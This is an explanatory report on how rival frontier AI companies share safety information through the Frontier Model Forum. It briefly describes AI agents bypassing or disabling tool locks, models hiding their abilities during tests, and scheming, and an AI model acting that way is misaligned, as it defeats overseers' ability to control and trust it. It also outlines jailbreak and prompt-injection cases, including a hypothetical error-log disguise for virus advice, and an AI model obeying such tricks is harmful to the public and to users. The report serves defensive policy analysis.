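# What rival frontier AI companies have agreed or proposed to share on safety

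## Why competing AI companies share some safety work and withhold the rest

Frontier AI companies, which develop general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, compete with one another but cooperate on a few safety topics. They warn each other about weaknesses and threats, two of them have run safety tests on each other's models, and three plan a joint standards body. Much of this work takes place through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The companies deliberately keep these exchanges narrow, and what each company withholds depends largely on how much disclosure would harm it.

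A case from April 2024 shows the choice a company faces when it finds a weakness that also affects its competitors' models. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found a simple way to get language models to give harmful answers that their developers had tried to block. The method worked on Claude, and the OECD's *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) as affected too. Before publishing its findings, Anthropic confidentially gave the details to researchers at universities and competing companies.

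Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which made the finding public, gives the company's reasons for sharing it. The weakness was hard to fix, and Anthropic expected a remedy sooner if more people worked on it. It also hoped to encourage developers to tell each other about such exploits. Anthropic would benefit from this too, since the next weakness may turn up at OpenAI or Google first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds that a developer can use what others tell it to revise its safety policies and emergency plans. Companies also have a reason to share that doesn't depend on goodwill. A person whom Claude refuses can try another company's model, so a fix at one firm may only move the misuse elsewhere.

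However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three fears that make companies hold back: regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage, and legal liability. In a case like Anthropic's, a rival could tell customers that Claude has a flaw, or infer something about how Anthropic trains it. A written warning also proves that the company knew of the problem by a certain date, which might later matter in court. Each additional recipient also increases the risk that the method will leak to people who would use it.

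Anthropic's decision was fairly easy, though, because the flaw also affected its rivals and the company planned to publish anyway. Disclosing a weakness found only in Claude would have been harder, as would disclosing that an unreleased model could do something no other model could.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and dangerous abilities

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, limiting who gets access, and monitoring use. A jailbreak, such as the one Anthropic found in 2024, is a reproducible technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

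A capability of concern is an ability of the model itself that could contribute to large-scale harm. The FMF's examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, offensive hacking, and autonomous action. The stronger these abilities are, the more damage a jailbreak can do, and in a very capable model a single gap in the safeguards can be enough to cause serious harm.

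Developers look for such abilities with dangerous-capability tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls frontier capability assessments. In a hacking test, for example, the model tries to find and exploit software flaws on its own, and testers count the tasks it completes. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement to a US congressional committee, the Forum's director reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test. Defenders will pay for the same ability because it lets them find and patch flaws. A test result is therefore safety information that also shows a rival how good the product is and how far the company's research has got, which makes it more delicate to share than a jailbreak.

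### What the companies compete over

Frontier AI companies compete for users, business customers and investors. In February 2026, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* described OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as mostly a consumer business and Anthropic as more focused on selling to other businesses. It discussed both as candidates for a stock-market listing, along with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was by then part of the rocket maker SpaceX. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are much larger technology groups for which AI is one business among several.

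AI companies sell capability, and each new model competes with other companies' models. In July 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the software company Cursor were preparing a model to rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. Three months later, Musk announced that the company's Grok Bot would run partly on Anthropic's Claude, Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*. That arrangement makes SpaceXAI both a competitor and a customer of Anthropic, so any weakness in Claude's safeguards is also a problem for SpaceXAI.

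Axios described the old partnerships between AI companies as turning into direct competition, but noted that circular funding leaves even fierce rivals dependent on each other's survival. That dependence is some reason to expect companies to share warnings about common dangers, but it gives them no reason to share training methods or release plans.

### Four forms of cooperation

These firms cooperate on safety in four ways, each more demanding for a competitor than the last: exchanging findings, testing each other's models, writing common standards, and agreeing to limit or slow development.

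Companies give up the least when they exchange findings, because the company that holds a finding decides whether to share it, with whom and in how much detail. It can also stop sharing if a recipient abuses its trust. Anthropic gave up very little when it warned its rivals in 2024.

When companies test each other's models, the developer loses much of that control. A competitor's staff choose the questions, and they may find faults that the developer missed, or knew about and would rather describe itself. Because these testers work for a rival, the developer needs some confidence that they will report fairly.

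A common standard reaches further still, since it also governs models that nobody has built yet. If companies agree on tests that a model must pass before release, those tests add cost and delay to every later model. The burden is uneven, because a rule that copies one firm's existing practice costs that firm almost nothing. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) lists Cohere, a smaller developer, among the competitors that have pushed back against the leading firms' calls for regulation. Those calls concern public rules, but the worry about who writes the rules applies just as well to a private body, such as the one that, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three companies are planning.

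An agreement to limit or slow development requires companies to give up part of what they compete over. Each company would gain most if the others held back and it did not, so such an agreement is of little use unless companies can check that the others are keeping it. It also raises the most serious questions under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Publishing a best-practice paper that binds nobody demands less of a company than opening its model to a rival's testers, and companies produced such papers early. The oldest issue brief in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* is an explainer on red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) from October 2023, three months after the Forum's launch. The ranking is rough, though, because standards demand more than such testing once a company must change its behaviour to meet them.

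### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The first prominent public promise to share came in July 2023, when the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains eight commitments. The second is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies firmly commit only to establishing or joining a forum to develop and adopt shared standards and best practices. That forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats, but the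 wording doesn't require a company to tell a rival any particular thing, or to do so by any particular time. The commitments also left open who would hold the companies to account, as Fortune (2023) pointed out when they appeared.

In the third commitment, companies promise to treat the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) as core intellectual property, and to restrict access to staff whose jobs require it. In the same document, then, companies agree both to talk to rivals about dangers and to guard their most valuable secrets more closely, for security as well as commercial reasons.

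Four of the seven companies launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, within a week of promising a forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The day after those two joined, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul, this time from sixteen companies. The governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) offers less on sharing than the 2023 text. It lists "to work toward information sharing" among current best practices, without specifying what companies would share or with whom.

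In the main part of the Seoul text, each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. These are parallel promises rather than a joint agreement to limit development. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges whether its own model has crossed them, and none promises to stop because a competitor has stopped.

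The signatories also promised to be open with the public about how they do this, except where disclosing sensitive commercial information would do disproportionate harm. More detailed information should go to "trusted actors", a group that explicitly includes home governments but not competitors. Rivals can read whatever a company publishes, so the frameworks also share some information with them, though it is limited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A competitor can learn from such a document how a company says it makes decisions, but much less about its test results.

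### Who is inside and who is outside

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table compares these lists with the FMF's membership.

| Company | Among the seven White House signatories of July 2023 | Seoul commitments | Safety policy published by December 2025 (METR) | FMF member |
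|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai | No | Yes | No | No |

Meserole listed the same six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in June 2026, and no seventh had been announced by December 2026. Membership determines who receives the warnings. All six have signed the Forum's March 2025 information-sharing agreement, which restricted the exchange to members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* set out a plan to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier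 companies.

xAI is the most conspicuous American absentee. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page asks applicants for evidence that they can build or deploy frontier models, for published guidelines on managing the risks, for safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, for support of outside research, and for at least three years of funding. xAI builds such models and has published a framework. Its absence might reflect its own choice or the Forum's judgement of its safety record, and the criteria alone cannot settle which.

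A different set of companies has made promises to governments. Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of a White House accord on AI in September 2026 but did not sign it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Signing either document does not give a company access to the FMF's private channel.

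Chinese developers are the least involved in this sharing. Three of them signed at Seoul or soon after, but none had published a safety policy by METR's count. DeepSeek, probably the best known abroad, is on none of the lists. The FMF's channel is also partly a defence against Chinese firms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies use it to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. Yet a jailbreak works just as well on a Chinese model as on an American one, and the case for warning its developer is the same as for warning OpenAI. For now, a Chinese developer's surest way to learn of a weakness found by an FMF member is to wait for the member to publish it.

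## The subjects the Frontier Model Forum works on

Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to identify best practices and help develop standards, advance the science of AI safety, and help industry, governments, academia and civil society share information. The Forum's *Our mission* page narrows this work to significant risks to public safety and security, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyber threats. Problems such as biased answers or copyright are therefore outside its main focus.

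The member companies fund the Forum through fees and fill its board. Its income was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Four of the six board members held posts in policy or global affairs. The companies' specialists in biology and security do much of the work on individual subjects. The Forum has the US tax status of a trade association, but its own policy bars it from lobbying. Its director, Meserole, declined to recommend specific policies when testifying to Congress in June 2026.

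The Forum's definition of a frontier model can include models from developers somewhat behind the leaders, because a model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Even so, only Amazon and Meta have joined the founders.

### What each workstream asks

The Frontier Model Forum divides its work into workstreams, in each of which experts from the member companies develop shared practices on one subject. In August 2024 it reported three workstreams on particular threats (biology, cyberattacks, and the security of AI systems) and two general ones, on safety evaluations and safety frameworks. The Forum now groups its evaluation papers with those on frameworks. Nuclear security was the last subject added. The Forum's 2025 annual report listed four workstreams, none of them nuclear, and its first nuclear publication appeared in January 2026 after about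 a year of preliminary research.

The frameworks workstream covers what a company's written plan for severe risks should contain and how the company should apply it. Members needed guidance quickly because the Seoul commitments gave them until February 2025 to publish such plans. The Forum issued a brief on a framework's components in November 2024 and another on thresholds in early February 2025. Four technical reports followed between April and August, covering tests for dangerous capabilities, risk categories and thresholds, safeguards, and outside assessments. A developer without a framework could use these reports to decide which capabilities would trigger extra precautions, how to test for them, and when to bring in an independent assessor.

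The Forum's AI-Bio work covers whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and how its developer would find out. Detailed test results can themselves be useful to an attacker, so one early brief proposed sorting them into three tiers before any are shared: public, trusted experts only, and private. A developer could adopt that sorting directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by function but recommends no particular combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure whether safeguards withstand new attacks.

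The Frontier Model Forum's most recent biology brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), covers general-purpose models operating specialist software. A biological design tool may require a user trained to choose it, prepare its inputs and interpret its output. An AI agent, a model that plans and uses tools with some independence, can increasingly do those jobs for a novice. It might also rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, or help restore abilities that the tool's makers had filtered out. Testing the model and the tool separately would miss these risks.

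The brief recommends that developers test agents with the biological tools connected, and monitor tool calls, code and data access as well as conversations, since no single request may look suspicious. It also advises against relying on locks built into the tools. Experiments at RAND, a research institute, suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable such locks. For riskier work, the brief suggests extra authorisation and human review.

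The Frontier Model Forum's paper on AI-Nuclear, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, concentrates on civilian sites and materials because the companies lack access to the classified information they would need to judge whether a model helps with weapon design. The paper draws on workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts at the workshops named theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases radiation on a large scale as the two worst outcomes.

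The experts saw AI mainly as a way to speed up existing threats. A model could, for example, piece together a facility's layout or weak points from scattered public documents. But an attacker's main obstacle is obtaining nuclear material, so stronger physical and computer security at the sites may help more than restrictions on models. The VCDNP likewise concluded that most of the burden would fall on the nuclear security community, and recommended lasting communication channels between that community and AI developers. Developers get less practical guidance on nuclear risks than on biological ones, because the Forum still lists shared threat models and unclassified tests as possible future work.

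The two remaining workstreams are AI-Cyber, which deals with attacks that people, or agents acting alone, could carry out with a model, and AI Security, which deals with attacks on the models and the systems around them. The security workstream has published briefs on using AI for cyber defence and on competitors copying models through their outputs. Its earliest paper, *Foundational Security Practices*, recommends familiar measures such as paying outsiders who report flaws, looking for signs of past break-ins, and controlling access to model weights.

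Meserole gave Congress an example of some newer precautions that agents need. An agent becomes especially dangerous to its own user when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. A malicious web page could then instruct it to send the data to an attacker. For higher-risk uses, a company can prevent any single agent from having all three abilities at once, although this makes each agent less useful.

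### How many publications on each subject

The Frontier Model Forum's dated list contains 24 publications from October 2023 to July 2026: eighteen issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. Nine deal with safety frameworks and general evaluation methods, five with biology, four with the security of AI systems, one with cyber risks and one with nuclear security. The other four cover subjects that span the workstreams, such as measuring training compute and reporting incidents.

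Some publications fit more than one subject. The brief on AI for cyber defence counts as security here because the Forum files it there, and the one cyber report also belongs to the frameworks series. The Forum has since added a rating scale for cyber jailbreaks, which brings the cyber total to two. The totals also don't measure effort very well, because the Forum withholds some biological and nuclear material that could help attackers.

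The publication dates show a clearer change of emphasis, from what a framework should look like to particular dangers. The Forum had published all nine general papers by August 2025. None of its eight publications from the first seven months of 2026 is a general paper, and two are about agents.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards for cyber risk

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, its first technical report to apply the general method to a single danger. The report also shows how far the Forum's six members agree.

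The process starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack what, how they would do it, and where they would normally get stuck. For example, a criminal group might steal a password but lack the skill to move from one computer to the rest of a hospital's network, a bottleneck that an AI model could remove by supplying that skill. Developers can then concentrate their tests and safeguards on the steps where AI help would make the most difference.

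The next step is to set a threshold, the point at which a company must do more testing, add safeguards, or restrict development or release. The report compares four ways of defining one:

- A compute threshold uses the amount of computation spent on training. It is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly.
- A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. It addresses the danger directly, but nobody can estimate such figures reliably.
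- A capability threshold names something the model can do.
- An outcome threshold names a harmful event and asks how far the model would help to bring it about.

Five of the six members use capability thresholds for cyber risks, and Meta uses outcomes. Their definitions mainly cover two dangers: a model that gives people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and a system that can carry out a whole attack without human help. The table summarizes the definitions in force in January 2026.

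| Company | What crosses the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled person in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them, or widespread economic damage through fraud |
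| Microsoft | Four levels; "high" means meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI | Two levels; "high" means removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

The same model could meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a model can help a computing student find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, but needs the student's guidance throughout. It would probably cross Amazon's threshold but might not cross Meta's, because Meta's two hacking thresholds require the model to discover flaws or take over a network automatically.

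To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs a capability assessment, which combines several tests with expert judgement. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model tries to solve hacking puzzles in an isolated environment. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model must carry out many steps in sequence. Controlled trials, in which people attempt tasks with and without the model, come closest to measuring how much it helps a human attacker.

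Each method has weaknesses. A model may have seen the answers to a public puzzle during training, and a cyber range may have no active defenders. Results also depend on the tools and prompts that testers give the model, and developers don't standardize these, so different companies' results are hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking at several results together, including whether a model does much better than existing resources at finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware or attacking a well-defended target. It doesn't say how many of these signs are enough.

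Members share fewer tests than their shared vocabulary suggests. The report's partial list of public benchmarks includes nine that members have cited. It lists only one company for seven of them, and three companies each for CyBench and SWE-bench Verified. CyBench can no longer show which of the strongest models is better, since Mythos got a perfect score, and SWE-bench Verified tests software engineering in general.

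Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards in layers. Safety training teaches the model to refuse requests for ransomware while still explaining how to defend against it. Classifiers, programs that sort text, look for dangerous requests and answers. Monitoring over time can catch a user who splits an attack into harmless-looking questions. A staged release gives vetted security professionals access first. Every layer has gaps. For example, further training can undo refusals, and a question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix it.

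The developer should then test the safeguards together, as customers will use them, because two filters that each work alone may still leave a gap when combined. The developer continues testing after release as attackers adapt. If the remaining risk is too high, it can limit access further or delay the release.

This sequence gives companies a common procedure but leaves several important decisions to them. Most definitions depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the members have not agreed how much help these words mean. They also have not agreed what "state of the art" security is, though a successful attack counts only if the target has it. It remains open whether small amounts of help to thousands of novices should be treated the same as a large amount of help to one group. The report does not prescribe an ideal mix of safeguards.

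Another gap is that most thresholds concern people with limited expertise, although highly skilled, state-backed groups may be able to do the most damage. Microsoft's top level is an exception because it explicitly includes a model that enables well-resourced experts to attack hardened targets in new ways.

### Autonomy without a workstream

None of the five workstreams is about loss of control, the danger that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the subject only in scattered places. It counts autonomy among its capabilities of concern, and its home page lists "some categories of advanced autonomous behavior" among the things that capability assessments look for. The July 2026 biology brief warns, in its one bullet point on loss of control, that agents working with little human involvement could make harmful activity harder to detect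 or interrupt.

The cyber report gives autonomy more weight, because fully automated attacks are one of the two main dangers it covers. It also mentions that models might conceal their abilities during tests, but leaves this to future work. Many of the safeguards it describes screen users' requests or control who gets access. These would do little to stop a model from pursuing an aim no user had given it, although safety training and monitoring the model's actions might help.

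The Forum comes closest to that problem in its January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which is about reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. That reasoning can reveal deception or unintended goals. The brief describes such monitoring as a useful layer of defence with clear limits.

The agenda therefore covers misuse broadly, but covers AI systems that act against their developers' wishes much less. Chemical weapons, the C in CBRN, are within its stated focus but have no workstream of their own. They come up in work that covers several threats, such as a July 2026 brief on testing models in different languages.

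### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023, pays independent researchers to study frontier models and develop tests for them. Its money came from the Forum's four founding companies, the investor Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations (Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation). The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million, and the 2025 annual report gives it as $12 million.

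The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The two rounds total at least $9.2 million, or roughly $400,000 per grant, which can pay for a serious research project but is a small sum for companies of this size.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, more than 100 proposals competed in the second round of funding. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. Another project concerns the oversight of networks of agents. Both projects are more directly related to loss of control than most of the Forum's workstreams. Other grants went to automated biosecurity tests and to a comparison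 of how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI.

The fund has already produced tools that let developers test their models without relying entirely on questions written by their own staff. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of which a scientist would normally take to an experienced colleague. Nemesys Insights developed about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial threats.

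The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* (June 2025) also describes a planned laboratory study. Novices would attempt advanced biological work, one group with AI assistance and the other with only the internet. This would test whether good answers from a model translate into practical skill, which a question set can't show. An independent board of biosafety and security experts would decide whether and when to release the results.

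The fund has become less independent, however. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran it at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which the AI companies fund and govern, then took over, so it now manages grants for research into those companies' models. Outsiders have less assurance than before that projects are chosen well, although this doesn't show that the Forum chooses badly, and the second round includes work on some awkward subjects. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to research.

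### Descriptions of practice or standards

Nearly all of the Forum's 24 publications can be faulted for describing what leading companies already do and requiring nothing of anyone, and the texts largely support that criticism. The February cyber report came from discussions among the members' own experts and calls its list of safeguards "not prescriptive", and the Forum presents its report on capability assessments as a snapshot of current practices. Agreement among the members is also weak evidence that a practice is good enough, because they are describing their own work.

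The Forum's best argument for its papers is that they feed into formal standards. In June 2026 Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to standards efforts, and pointed to work on INCITS 594, a US project to standardise how companies manage risks unique to frontier AI. The Forum also commented in September 2025 on a draft outline for a testing standard from NIST, the US standards agency.

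The cyber report suggests another reason not to set a strict standard too early. Researchers don't yet know which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, and models quickly become too capable for the tests to measure. An early standard could tie companies to measurements that are no longer informative.

That is a good reason not to set a pass mark today, but a weaker one for leaving "significant" help undefined or letting each company decide how much of its evidence to explain. Members could agree to state both in a common form while they go on arguing about the tests. A finished INCITS standard might help with that, but it would bind a company only if a law, a contract or the company's own commitment required it.

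## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's papers are public, but its members exchange more sensitive findings privately, under an agreement the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. All six members signed it, and all were still parties to it when Meserole described it to Congress in June 2026.

The agreement is voluntary. The Forum says it enables members to share information, and has never publicly mentioned a duty to share, a deadline, or a penalty for withholding a finding. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) called it a "side agreement", which suggests that firms sign it separately from joining the Forum.

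Members' technical experts and lawyers spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum briefed members on lessons from each other's publications, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports, and helped to notify researchers at the other firms. A signed agreement should make such warnings easier to send, because researchers don't have to wait for lawyers to negotiate terms for each disclosure.

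The Forum has not published the agreement's text. Its public descriptions cover what members may share and what recipients may do with it, but give very little detail about procedure.

### What members may share

A finding has to fit one of three categories. The broadest is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, meaning anything that may compromise the safety, security or intended functionality of a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (designed to make a model malfunction), data poisoning (planting corrupt material in a model's training data) and other attempts to bypass safeguards.

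The next category is threats, which the Forum defines as directed at gaining unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulating them. Its examples are possible attackers, their routes of attack, and cyber-threat indicators, such as an internet address that an intruder has used before. Read literally, the definition excludes some attacks that people carry out using the models. A criminal who asks for help with ransomware through an ordinary paid account, for example, has not gained unauthorised access. Members may share such cases anyway, since OpenAI's threat reports deal largely with this kind of misuse. Members also use the channel to detect attempts to copy a model through its outputs, but these fit the definition only if copying counts as unauthorised access or manipulation.

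The third category is capabilities of concern, such as help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous action. The Forum has not explained how much detail members give, which could range from full test results to only a warning that a certain ability has appeared. It is also unclear whether members share anything about unreleased models.

These categories are broader than the Forum's description of the agreement as narrow suggests. All the examples are things that "may" be included, and "intended functionality" could cover almost any fault. The main limit is the agreement's stated purpose, which is to manage key risks to national security and public safety, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats. A jailbreak that only makes a model swear would therefore probably not qualify, even though it bypasses a safeguard. Prices, release dates and general training methods fit none of the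 categories.

Some safety problems are hard to classify under the agreement. If a model deliberately hid its abilities during a test, its developer could call that a flaw in intended functionality or a sign of autonomy. The Forum's public examples don't include deception by a model, so members would have to decide whether the agreement covers it.

The Frontier Model Forum defends the limited scope on practical grounds. Under a vague mandate, companies may send each other many low-value reports, while an important one reaches nobody because no one was assigned to receive it. Limiting sharing to defined subjects lets the Forum connect teams at different companies that are working on the same defences.

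### What recipients may do with it

The agreement also restricts how a company uses what it receives. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a list of nine covered uses, the only ones permitted. It has not published a list of forbidden uses, so the examples in the right-hand column below are inferences from its wording.

| Covered use | What it allows | What it appears to exclude |
|---|---|---|
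| Threat detection and security | Improving threat detection, profiling attackers and recording signs of a break-in | Profiling a rival's customers in order to win them over |
| Safe development of models | Safety-specific training, for example on synthetic data that addresses a known safety gap | Training on the same material to make a model more capable |
| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures for particular threats | Planning for ordinary outages |
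| Model evaluations | Designing benchmarks and red-teaming exercises that identify and reduce safety and security risks | Measuring how far ahead a rival's product is |
| Safeguards | Improving defences against known attacks | Copying a rival's filter to save money |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations | Research into new product features |
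| Safety guidance development | Writing internal policies and compliance procedures directly related to safety and security | Briefing sales staff on a competitor's weaknesses |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detecting anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse | Tracking users for advertising |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing security gaps in the company's own systems | Looking for flaws in a rival's systems |

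Six of the nine descriptions contain an explicit restriction, such as "solely" or "limited to". The description of safety research is the loosest, with no such restriction and a scope that includes independent evaluations of capabilities as well as safety. A test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack also gives some evidence of whether it can complete long software projects, which customers pay for.

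Even the tighter descriptions allow mixed motives. Suppose a company trains its filter on a rival's collection of jailbreaks, and the filter gets better at telling attacks from chemistry homework. The company's product improves because its model refuses fewer legitimate customers. This probably falls within the rules, because the company used the jailbreaks to improve a safeguard and the commercial benefit was a side effect. Banning every such benefit would be unworkable, since customers generally prefer safer models.

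Enforcement is the harder problem. An engineer who learns from a warning how a competitor's filter works will still know it after moving to a product team. The Forum has not disclosed whether recipients must keep the material away from product teams, whether anyone audits its use, or what happens to a company that breaks the rules. The six companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that abused a warning might stop receiving them. But this would deter abuse only if the sender had a good chance of finding out.

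### One finding followed through the agreement

Suppose testers at Google DeepMind discover that their model will give usable advice on growing a dangerous virus if they disguise the request as an error log from laboratory software. They suspect the trick also works on competitors' models.

The disguise is a jailbreak, so it fits the first category, and it falls within the agreement's purpose because of the biological danger. The model's answers might also belong in the third category, because they show the extent of its virology knowledge. Google could share the disguise and would have good reason to leave out the answers, since they could help an attacker if they leaked.

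If Google decides to share, only the other five members could receive the information through the agreement. SpaceXAI and Mistral would not, though Google could presumably still warn them directly or publish the finding, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak in 2024. The agreement's full terms on this are not public. It is also unclear whether Google must tell all five members or may choose among them, and whether the Forum's own staff would see the details. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, and it is unclear from the public documents whether they could pass the warning on to those developers.

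If OpenAI receives the warning, its staff may try the disguise on their own models and add it to their red-teaming exercises. They may generate thousands of variations and train the next model to refuse them. They may also adjust their filters, search for accounts that have already tried the disguise, and write a plan for dealing with anyone who succeeds. Each of these steps fits at least one of the nine uses.

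OpenAI is not allowed to tell a hospital choosing between the two companies that Google's model gives out advice on viruses. If Google did include its model's answers, OpenAI cannot use them to train a better biology assistant. It also cannot use what the attack reveals about Google's filters to plan its own product.

It is less clear whether OpenAI could test Google's next model to see if the disguise still works. The agreement allows "vulnerability assessments" only of a company's own systems. It does not limit "model evaluations" this way, so OpenAI could argue that the test is allowed if its aim is to reduce a safety risk.

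OpenAI might already have found the same trick when the warning arrived. Confidentiality agreements commonly exempt information that the recipient already had, and without such an exemption a warning could restrict what OpenAI does with its own discovery. The Forum has not said publicly whether its agreement includes this exemption. It also hasn't mentioned a deadline for recipients to act or a duty to tell the sender whether a fix worked.

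### What members shared in the first year

The Frontier Model Forum published the first results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository can be more useful than a single warning because a company can run the whole collection against every new model to see whether old attacks work again.

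The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. These are requests that could come from a legitimate user or an attacker, such as a question about how a piece of malware avoids detection. If a model refuses them all to avoid helping attackers, it is of little use to defenders. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models should respond, and datasets for testing the models.

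In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but it didn't describe any of them. It has not published how many findings members shared, how many came from each company, how long fixes took, or how often members held findings back or declined requests for more detail. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, Logan Graham, who leads the frontier red team at Anthropic, a Forum member, told US lawmakers that the industry needs quick channels for new information about AI threats, and that companies must be able to warn each other as well as the government.

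None of the items the Forum named is clearly a capability of concern. The February update implies that members shared information in all three categories, but most of its examples are about flaws and defences. There is therefore the least public evidence of members sharing information about capabilities of concern, which is likely to hurt a company most.

Keeping the findings themselves secret is reasonable, since attackers could use a published repository of working jailbreaks. Secrecy is harder to justify for aggregate data, such as the number of findings in each category and the typical time to a fix. These figures would give attackers little help, and the Forum could publish them without naming any company.

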